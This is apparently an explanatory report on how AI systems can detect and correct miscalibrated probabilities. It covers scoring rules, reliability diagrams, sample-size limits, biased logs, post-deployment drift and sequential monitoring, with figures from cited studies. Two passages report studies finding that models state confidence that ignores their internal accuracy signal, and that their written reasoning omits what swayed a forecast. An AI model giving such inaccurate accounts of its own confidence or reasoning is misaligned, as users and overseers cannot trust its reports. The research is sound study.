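# How AI Systems Can Monitor and Correct the Calibration of Their Own Probabilities

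## What calibration is and what a system can get wrong

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events given those probabilities occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. Judging her calibration takes many forecasts, because a dry day after an 80% forecast is not in itself a mistake. The idea developed in meteorology and statistics. It matters for artificial intelligence because people, and increasingly other programs, act on the confidence that AI systems express.

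Suppose a language model answers a thousand questions and gives, for each answer, the probability that it is correct. The model is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are right, and likewise at every other level. Accuracy is a separate property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, although nobody could use its ratings to pick out the wrong answers.

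The most common failure is overconfidence. A system is overconfident about events when its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies warrant, and about its answers when its stated confidence is higher than the rate at which they are correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained to forecast news events. The model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its forecasts were right. As the researchers increased the randomness of the model's word choices, its answers to the same question disagreed more, but its average confidence hardly changed.

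### Measuring the fault

Suppose a forecaster has 100 resolved predictions, meaning their outcomes are known. She gave 50 events a 90% chance, and 35 of them happened. She gave the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 happened. The frequencies were 70% and 30%, so her forecasts were off by 20 percentage points in each group.

The usual summary of such misses is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the predictions into groups ("bins") by stated probability and averages the gaps:

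ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |fₖ − pₖ|

Here N is the number of predictions, nₖ is the number in bin k, pₖ is the average stated probability in that bin, and fₖ is the share of the bin's predictions that came true. For this forecaster the sum is 0.5 · |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.2.

ECE is easy to read, but it can easily be low even when the forecasts are poor. The result can depend on the choice of bins. If all hundred forecasts go into a single bin, the average forecast is 50% and half the events happened, so the error falls to 0, because the overstatement in the high forecasts cancels the understatement in the low ones. A forecaster with no skill can also bring ECE close to zero by stating the overall frequency every time.

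The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The forecaster favored the correct outcome in seventy predictions, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and the wrong outcome in thirty, with a penalty of 0.81 each. The average penalty is 0.25.

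The Brier score is useful because it gives a forecaster no reason to misstate her probabilities. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score (lower is better) is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A score is called a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she holds. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty is |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% then expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she does better by exaggerating.

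A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier score and the logarithmic score as strictly proper. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The plain error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it uses only which side of 50% a forecast falls on. If one forecaster says 90% and 10% where another says 70% and 30% for the same events, both have the same error rate, 30% in this example.

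The Brier score also splits into parts with separate meanings:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)²

Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

Uncertainty = f(1 − f)

where f is the overall frequency of the event. Reliability is a misleading name for the first term, which is a penalty for miscalibration and equals 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with high outcome frequencies from cases with low ones. Uncertainty belongs to the events themselves, and no forecaster can alter it. The split rests on a standard fact about variance, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out. Within each of the forecaster's two groups, the average squared error is the squared gap between forecast and frequency (0.04) plus the scatter of outcomes around that frequency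 (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). That scatter is in turn the overall scatter (0.25) less the spread between the groups (0.04). The full sum is therefore 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score decomposes in this manner.

Two other forecasters, predicting the same hundred events, help illustrate the terms. One says 50% every time. The other sorts the events into the same two groups as the original forecaster but assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%.

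| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Says 70% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The original forecaster ties with the one who always says 50% on the Brier score, because her overconfidence worsened her score by exactly as much as telling the events apart improved it. The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses more heavily, so she ranks last on it. Honest reporting is the best strategy under every strictly proper score, but two such scores can rank the same miscalibrated forecasters differently.

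Moving her from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% only requires a recalibration map, a function that turns the probability a system first produced into the one it reports. Resolution stays at 0.04 because the same events are still in the same two groups. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, argues that a forecaster with fixed evidence can do no better than be calibrated, and that any further gain requires different evidence. This assumes that different evidence always leads to a different forecast, but a forecaster who lumps unlike cases together can still gain resolution from evidence she already has.

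### Three numbers that pass for a model's probability

Which number to check is less obvious for a language model than for a human forecaster, who announces only one. The phrase "the model's confidence" may mean quite different things in different studies.

Some people use a language model's "probabilities" to mean its word probabilities. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This differs from the probability that the answer is true. For example, an answer with several accepted spellings has its probability split among them. In a mathematics problem, the tokens of the working also have probabilities, and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that a confidence figure depends on which tokens one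 includes and how one combines them.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions and computed each answer's average token probability in different contexts. These scores averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models mostly looked underconfident after the bare question, with average scores below their accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and overconfident after the original prompt, with average scores above their accuracy in all 20.

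Stated confidence is the probability a model writes down that its answer is correct. Users see this number, and it is often too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in the models it tested, and 25 to 60 points above the word probabilities on the same items. Researchers are still studying how a model arrives at the number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the model simply reads out word probabilities or makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

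The remaining candidate is an estimate read from internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. Researchers leave the model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those numbers whether the answer is right. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sarfati and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

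That comparison somewhat favors the probe. The researchers trained it on forecasts already marked right or wrong, which helped set the scale of its numbers, and they didn't adjust the stated figures in the same way. AUROC is a fairer test because it depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The probe and stated confidence had practically equal AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), so for this model the probe's advantage was in the scale of its numbers. In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked answers better (0.783 against 0.691). In a model trained for calibrated mathematical reasoning, stated confidence adjusted by a recalibration map had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). An internal estimate can hold more information than the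 stated figure, but it isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Nearly all of these measurements come from open models, most of them small. There is little evidence about the largest commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

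### Where the error enters

A miscalibrated number is the end of a process, and Bayes' theorem gives a way to take that process apart. Before some piece of evidence arrives, a system holds a prior probability for a hypothesis. Afterwards it should hold a posterior probability, which depends on the prior and on how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

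posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log [P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)]

In *Bayes' rule*, Yudkowsky (2016) recommends this form because it lets one add up the strength of evidence. Each independent piece of evidence contributes a fixed amount, whatever the starting point.

Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) give a medical example. A disease affects 2% of a population. A test comes back positive for 96% of people who have the disease and 8% of people who do not. The prior odds are 2 to 98, a positive result multiplies them by 96/8 = 12, and the posterior odds are 24 to 98, a probability of about 20%. In natural logarithms of the odds, the same calculation is −3.89 + 2.48 = −1.41. A doctor who gives a different figure may have gone wrong in any of four places.

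She may have the wrong prior. If the people who come to her clinic have symptoms, and 10% of them have the disease, a positive result should raise her probability to 57%, not 20%. A wrong prior shifts all her probabilities in the same direction and by the same amount in log-odds.

She may give the evidence the wrong weight. A standard model multiplies the prior log-odds by a weight a and the evidence by a weight b, and Bayes' theorem requires both to be 1. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) traces this model to Grether's 1980 work. A doctor who ignores the prior (a = 0) says 92%, which is an extreme case of base-rate neglect. One who says 7% has moved too little from the prior, which is called conservatism. Shavit points out that conservatism alone does not show which weight is wrong. In this example, 7% could result from b = 0.5 with a = 1, or from a = 1.32 with b = 1.

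Separating the weight given to the prior from the weight given to the evidence takes many cases in which the two vary independently. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) fitted both weights to the judgments of human subjects and found that they gave too little weight to earlier beliefs and too much to new signals. Language models can err the other way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the shift in a model's log-odds after a piece of evidence with the shift implied by the model's own word probabilities. In models of up to 14 billion parameters trained only to predict text, the observed shifts were about 0.30 to 0.48 times the implied size. This looks like underweighted evidence, but Imran and colleagues leave the cause open and suspect that the low probability of their evidence sentences as text contributed. Their test measures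 coherence, which is whether a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability. It does not compare the probabilities with outcomes, so it cannot show whether the models were calibrated.

The reasoning between prior and posterior can fail even when both inputs are sound. Suppose the doctor receives two positive results from the same blood sample and treats them as independent. She multiplies the odds by 12 twice and arrives at 75%. The result is the same as if she had doubled the weight b, but she weighed a single test correctly and then counted it twice. A language model's written reasoning may not reveal such errors, because it can omit things that influenced the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed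 no corresponding change.

Finally, a system may reach a sound probability but report a different one. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this is the main problem with stated confidence. In open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly and another that tracked its stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, so the stated confidence drew very little on the accuracy signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points to a milder form of the problem. In four models, a recalibration map cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, which suggests that the ratings held useful information but were on the wrong scale.

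Even if relabelling corrects the record, the report may not have been at fault. The forecaster with the hundred predictions gave 90% forecasts that were too high and 10% forecasts that were too low. A single wrong prior cannot fully explain this, because it would have pushed all her forecasts the same way. If she starts each case at even odds, her stated log-odds are 2.6 times what the frequencies warrant, and she could have produced this record by weighing every piece of evidence 2.6 times too heavily, by counting the same evidence repeatedly, or by concluding 70% and announcing 90%. Changing 90% to 70% repairs the record in all three cases.

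An AI system needs a way to notice when its probabilities are off, even though outcomes may arrive late or never. It then has to decide which part to change: the prior, the weight it gives to evidence, the reasoning, or only the number it reports.

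## Detecting miscalibration from predictions that have been resolved

An AI system can detect miscalibration most directly by recording its probabilities and comparing them with the outcomes once those are known. Each log entry needs the probability, the time of the forecast, the information the system had, the type of question and, eventually, the outcome. It helps to store both the probability the user saw and the one the system produced before any recalibration map changed it, since either may be miscalibrated.

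Logging the time of each prediction and the information behind it guards against hindsight. Researchers often can't wait for outcomes, so they run backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened using only what was available beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily later information gets in. Search engines set to return only old pages also returned newer material. One version of GPT-4o had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023, but it gave the date of a November 2023 meeting after the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed. The log should therefore keep the retrieved text as well as the date of each entry.

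Filtering out suspected leaks afterwards can itself distort measured calibration. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three language models on 568 questions, some of which had resolved as early as 2019. It flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models had answered them correctly with a probability above 95% or below 5%, and it ran its analyses with and without them. This filter removes confident forecasts only when they were right, so the remaining forecasts make the models look more overconfident than they are.

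### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against their stated probabilities. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, builds it from the same kind of bins as the expected calibration error, often ten. Each bin becomes a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points lie below the diagonal at high probabilities, where events happen less often than stated, and above it at low probabilities. The forecaster with a hundred predictions from the previous section would have two points, at (0.9, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.3).

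Wide bins can hide errors, because opposite errors within a bin cancel, as they did when all of that forecaster's predictions shared one bin. Bins of equal width work especially badly for rare events. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied a model that predicted death within 30 days of surgery. About 1% of operations led to a death in that period, and more than three-quarters of the patients had a predicted risk below 3.8%. With ten bins of equal width, nearly all the predictions would fall into the lowest bin. Bins that each hold the same number of predictions avoid this problem.

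Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few cases and its observed frequency varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at each of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, her expected calibration error will average about 0.10 even though her true error is zero. With a thousand forecasts at each level, it will average about 0.01. Chance has an even larger effect on the maximum calibration error, which *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) defines as the largest gap in any bin, because that gap is often in the bin with the fewest cases.

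Dietterich prefers to replace the bins with a kernel, which estimates the frequency at a given probability from all nearby predictions, weighting the closest most heavily. This removes the artefacts at bin edges, but someone still has to choose how wide to make the kernel. It makes sense to draw the diagram in several ways and distrust any feature that appears in only one.

Another option is to fit a straight line on the log-odds scale:

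log-odds of the event = α + β × stated log-odds

A calibrated system has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. The forecaster with the hundred predictions has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.39. Fitting a line uses all the data at once, but it misses any error that doesn't follow a straight line.

The intercept and slope can also help identify the cause of miscalibration. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used at one where 20% do. If nothing else differs between the hospitals, the model has the wrong prior and its log-odds are all 0.81 too low, so the intercept moves to 0.81 while the slope stays at 1. A low slope is less informative, because any of the three explanations given earlier for the forecaster's record would produce one.

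### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose a system gives 100 independent events an 80% chance each, and 70 of them happen. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The 10-point shortfall is 2.5 standard errors, and a calibrated system would have one at least that large about 1% of the time. If 14 of 20 events happen, the frequency is still 70%, but the standard error is 8.9 points, so the shortfall is only 1.1 standard errors. A calibrated system would have a shortfall at least that large about 20% of the time.

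A system needs many resolved forecasts to be fairly sure of catching a calibration error. If its 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, it needs about 140 of them for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If they come true 75% of the time, it needs about 530. These numbers assume it tests only one probability level. If it tests ten bins separately at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of finding a "significant" error in at least one, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

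All of this assumes independence, but forecasts about the same election, market or patient tend to be wrong together. If every pair of outcomes among n forecasts at the same probability has a correlation of ρ, the record carries as much information about the frequency as this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 100 forecasts are worth only 100/10.9, or about 9, independent ones. The standard error rises from 4 points to 13, so the shortfall that looked like strong evidence is only 0.8 standard errors. Adding more forecasts of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. Spreading the forecasts across unrelated topics helps much more. If the 100 forecasts cover twenty such topics, with five forecasts each and a correlation of 0.1 only within a topic, they are worth about 71 independent ones.

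Paleka and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system forecasting American politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023 picks one winner of the presidential election and bases every other forecast on that guess. The system would have an even chance of looking brilliant or failing completely. Hundreds of resolved questions would then provide little more evidence about its calibration than a single question, so the log should also record which entries depend on the same event.

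### Errors that cancel between groups

Even with a large log of independent forecasts, a system can pass the test while being badly miscalibrated on particular subjects. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to each of 1,000 political events and 1,000 sporting events, and 900 of the political events and 700 of the sporting events happen. Overall, 1,600 of the 2,000 events happen, exactly 80%, but the forecasts are 10 points too low for politics and 10 points too high for sport.

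Splitting the log by topic exposes this error, but others may remain at finer divisions, such as long-range forecasts about sport. Multicalibration is the requirement that a system be calibrated within every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. For each group g and each stated probability v, it requires

|P(event | case in g, stated probability v) − v| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. One forecast can count as sport, as long-range and as based on a single source, and it has to fit the frequencies for all three. A system that finds a gap in some group can adjust the probabilities there and check again until no gap above the tolerance remains. Someone must fix the list of groups before seeing the outcomes, because with hindsight it is always possible to pick out a group of failures (the statistician Philip Dawid's argument about arbitrary test sets, which the report takes up later,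 turns on a related freedom).

Checking calibration within groups takes a lot of data. If detecting a 10-point error takes about 140 cases at each probability level, a group that uses ten levels needs roughly 1,400 cases. If that group makes up 1% of the log, the log needs 140,000. Checking 100 groups at ten levels also requires 1,000 comparisons, and about 50 of them would fail by chance at the 5% level. Guarding against these false alarms raises the requirement from about 140 cases per comparison to about 400. Because overlapping groups share cases, adding more groups requires much less additional data than adding smaller ones.

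Davis and colleagues ran into both problems. They trained models on operations performed in 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tracked the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, with 1.74 million operations in all. In the model that predicted pneumonia after surgery, calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women. A monitor that measured calibration only across the whole population triggered four updates, which improved calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of the operations. Data on women were limited from the start. In the first test of the mortality model, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.34 lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.67 to 0.09, so the gap could have been very large or due to chance.

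### Biases in the log

More data doesn't help if the logged predictions are unrepresentative. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, ten have happened. The other ninety could still happen, so their predictions remain open. The log now holds ten resolved predictions at 30%, all of which came true.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster predicting 100,000 unscheduled events. Until the last deadline passed, events appeared to happen more often than forecast. He then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions had a scheduled date still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency by 1.47 percentage points.

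Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not yet passed, even if the answer is already known, so the log must also record that date. The bias is reversed for questions about survival. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which could resolve early only as "no". This pattern can also reveal answers in a backtest, because a model that knows a question has already resolved can sometimes work out how. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another were trivial for this reason.

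A second bias arises when a system answers only if it is confident. Dietterich recommends giving a classifier a model of its own competence so that it declines to answer below some threshold. This may be good for users, but it leaves gaps in the log. If the stated probability alone decides which questions get an answer, the log has no data on lower probabilities, but the frequencies at the remaining levels stay correct. If the system also drops answers that fail some other check, the 80% answers it keeps will probably be right more often than its 80% answers in general. Using that log to adjust all the system's probabilities would raise some that should not be raised. The system can avoid this by recording a probability for each question it declines and finding out the true answers to a random sample of those questions.

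The forecast may also change the outcome. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied a hospital system that predicted whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours and put high-risk patients on a list for the ward team. If the team treats a patient with a 60% risk and prevents the transfer, the log shows no transfer, and a forecast that may have been accurate looks too high. A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Another system in the study predicted sepsis, using a doctor's diagnosis as the outcome, and a doctor who has just seen a sepsis alert may be more likely to diagnose it. Recording whether anyone acted on the forecast helps, but patients whose doctors acted differ from the rest. Withholding a random share of forecasts from users gives the cleanest comparison, which is easy to do for sports results but often unacceptable in a hospital.

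### Drift after deployment

Calibration can also get worse after a system has passed every test. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, during which the models did not change. Each cell below gives the values before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A: need for intensive care | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
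| B: sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| C: diagnostic support | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| D: risk from medical images | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

All four systems became overconfident. In systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while AUROC, which measures ranking, had barely moved, so someone watching only AUROC would have noticed the overconfidence late. In system D, by contrast, AUROC fell early, while the slope was still within the range expected by chance.

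The decline was more strongly correlated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patient population. These correlations come from one organisation, and the systems' own influence on treatment could have contributed, although the slope was only weakly associated with how staff responded to alerts in the two systems that recorded this. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for system A and two to eight weeks for system C, so any check that relies on outcomes is delayed by at least that long.

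*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found a similar pattern in a much larger population. It applied a model of severe tooth loss, trained on a 2016 American health survey, to later surveys up to 2024. AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from almost exactly 1 to 0.79, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.035. In a simulation over several years, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that a model that was never retrained ended with an expected calibration error of 0.052, compared with 0.031 for one retrained weekly.

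However, time since training is a poor guide to when to check calibration. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict whether users will click, and the models' calibration error rose and fell over the following days with no steady trend. None of these studies tested a language model, so a language model's calibration may decline at a different rate.

### Checking continually

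A system whose calibration may drift has to keep checking it, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A team that tests each month's new forecasts at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system stays perfectly calibrated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a false alarm is almost certain with daily tests.

Sequential tests limit false alarms even when calibration is checked repeatedly. They treat the check as a series of bets against the forecaster. Suppose a system always says 80% and a skeptic suspects that the true rate is 70%. The skeptic starts with a stake of 1. Each time the event happens, the stake is multiplied by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and each time it doesn't, by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If 80% is right, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality,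 the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the test runs or how often anyone looks.

This freedom makes miscalibration slower to detect. After 70 successes in 100 forecasts, the stake is about 16.7, still below the threshold of 20, although a single test planned for 100 forecasts would have rejected the 80% figure. If the true rate is 70%, the stake takes a little over 100 forecasts on average to reach the threshold.

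The guarantee allows outcomes to depend on one another, but it requires each probability to be right given everything that came before, including earlier outcomes. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses a sequential monitor for this reason on a robot whose data violated the assumptions of ordinary tests. Even under the strongest simulated drift, the monitor raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 runs. Overlapping forecasts cause another problem. A system that forecasts inflation a year ahead every month makes many new forecasts before the first outcome arrives. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying the bets together is then no longer valid, and that one of the fixes makes the test much weaker.

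Other monitors look for changes in calibration. Farran's method records where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution and raises an alarm when the pattern shifts. It will never detect overconfidence that has been constant from the start, and it may raise an alarm when calibration improves. In 10,000 simulated data streams, it raised a false alarm in 3.8%. It detected abrupt changes after an average of 77 observations, but took 1,919 to detect changes that began in one region of the data and spread. An older detector called ADWIN did better, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27 observations for abrupt changes and 115 for spreading ones, but it has no guarantee when used indefinitely. Four other common detectors, run at their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of the streams or more.

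A monitor's guarantee against false alarms can also fail in practice. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a sequential monitor to a mechanism that continually corrected the forecasts of three pretrained models. The monitor tracked the size of forecast errors, and its guarantee assumed that the order of those errors carried no information. Under that assumption, about 7 of 135 runs on real data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes in the data, but the monitor also raised an alarm in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. When Han and Qu replaced the mechanism's errors with random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

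This matters for any system that corrects itself, because each correction changes the errors that the monitor measures next. The alarms also did harm, because each one made the mechanism adapt more aggressively. On a stream of weather data, this raised one model's final error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1, and with the other two models the correction failed completely. Han and Qu recommend running the complete system on data without drift and counting the alarms before deploying such a monitor.

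Knowing what kind of change set off an alarm is also useful. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and all the probabilities may be too low even though the model still weighs the differences between borrowers correctly. To separate errors in the overall level from errors in weighing those differences, Xu takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and tests only which loans they were. Adding the same amount to every loan's log-odds changes how many people repay early but doesn't affect this test, which depends only on the calibration slope.

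From 2016 to 2025, Xu monitored two models on 20,000 loans a month, one retrained every January and the other left unchanged after 2015. The alarm for the overall level went off for both models in January 2018. A separate detector for changes in the slope signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019, but neither model set off the alarm for a slope below Xu's preset limit. Under Xu's procedure, a team corrects the intercept when the level alarm goes off, and reviews how the model relates borrowers' scores to repayment only if the slope falls below that limit.

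## Detecting miscalibration before outcomes are known

A system that forecasts events in 2040 can't wait until then to find out whether its probabilities are well calibrated, and nobody checks most of the answers that language models give. Without outcomes, a system can still look for signs of miscalibration by comparing its probabilities with one another, answering the same question several times, judging its own answers, or reading its internal activations. It can also measure whether a new case resembles those it has already been tested on.

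### Probabilities that contradict one another

Suppose a system gives a new venture a 70% chance of success and, in answer to a separate question, a 15% chance of failure. If success and failure are the only possible outcomes, the numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 85%. At least one is too low, so this coherence check reveals an error before the venture's outcome is known.

Adding 7.5 points to each number would lower the combined Brier penalty by about 0.011 whether the venture succeeds or fails. The improvement is guaranteed but small, and the forecast of success may get worse. If 40% of such ventures succeed, 77.5% is further off than 70% was, and the whole gain comes from the forecast of failure. A system that gave 77.5% and 22.5% from the start would have passed the test.

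Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ran this test on 16 models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of the bad one. Their score is equivalent to

Skew = P(good outcome) + P(bad outcome) − 100

with both probabilities in percent. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7. When a scenario stated the relevant probability outright, every model repeated it correctly, so the errors arose only when the models had to form their own estimates.

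The score doesn't justify the label "optimistic". Swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged, so a positive score means only that the two probabilities are too high in total. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones, which looks more like a tendency to overrate whatever the question mentions than like optimism. A truly optimistic system that gave every venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score 0, while the system with 70% and 15% would count as pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama partly address this by comparing each average with 50%, and conclude that Sonnet underrates good outcomes. But their scenarios have no actual outcomes, so there is no evidence that 50% is the right average.

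They also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. The score fell for all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose for all four from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The other two models were from Google's Gemma family and from Mistral, and the score rose for one and fell for the other.

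A lower score is better only if it is closer to zero. Post-training moved Qwen3-14B from +16.1 to −0.1, but it moved Qwen3-4B from +0.4 to −15.5. Of the nine Qwen and Llama pairs, four ended closer to zero and five further away. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families' training rewarded different things, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, but they haven't tested this. Two of the four Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training, which weakens the comparison.

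Models can pass one coherence check and fail another. In one study, five of the models tested rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone in at most 10% of cases. But when the researchers strengthened the evidence step by step, the models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons.

### Whether coherent forecasters are accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more coherent models also forecast better. They asked each model groups of logically related questions and measured a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

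violation = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is 0 when p and q add up to 1. The venture's score is 0.033, more than three times the 0.01 threshold for failing the check. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting platforms.

The table gives the correlation across models between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent models also tend to forecast less accurately.

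| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check did not, possibly because it is too easy to pass. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

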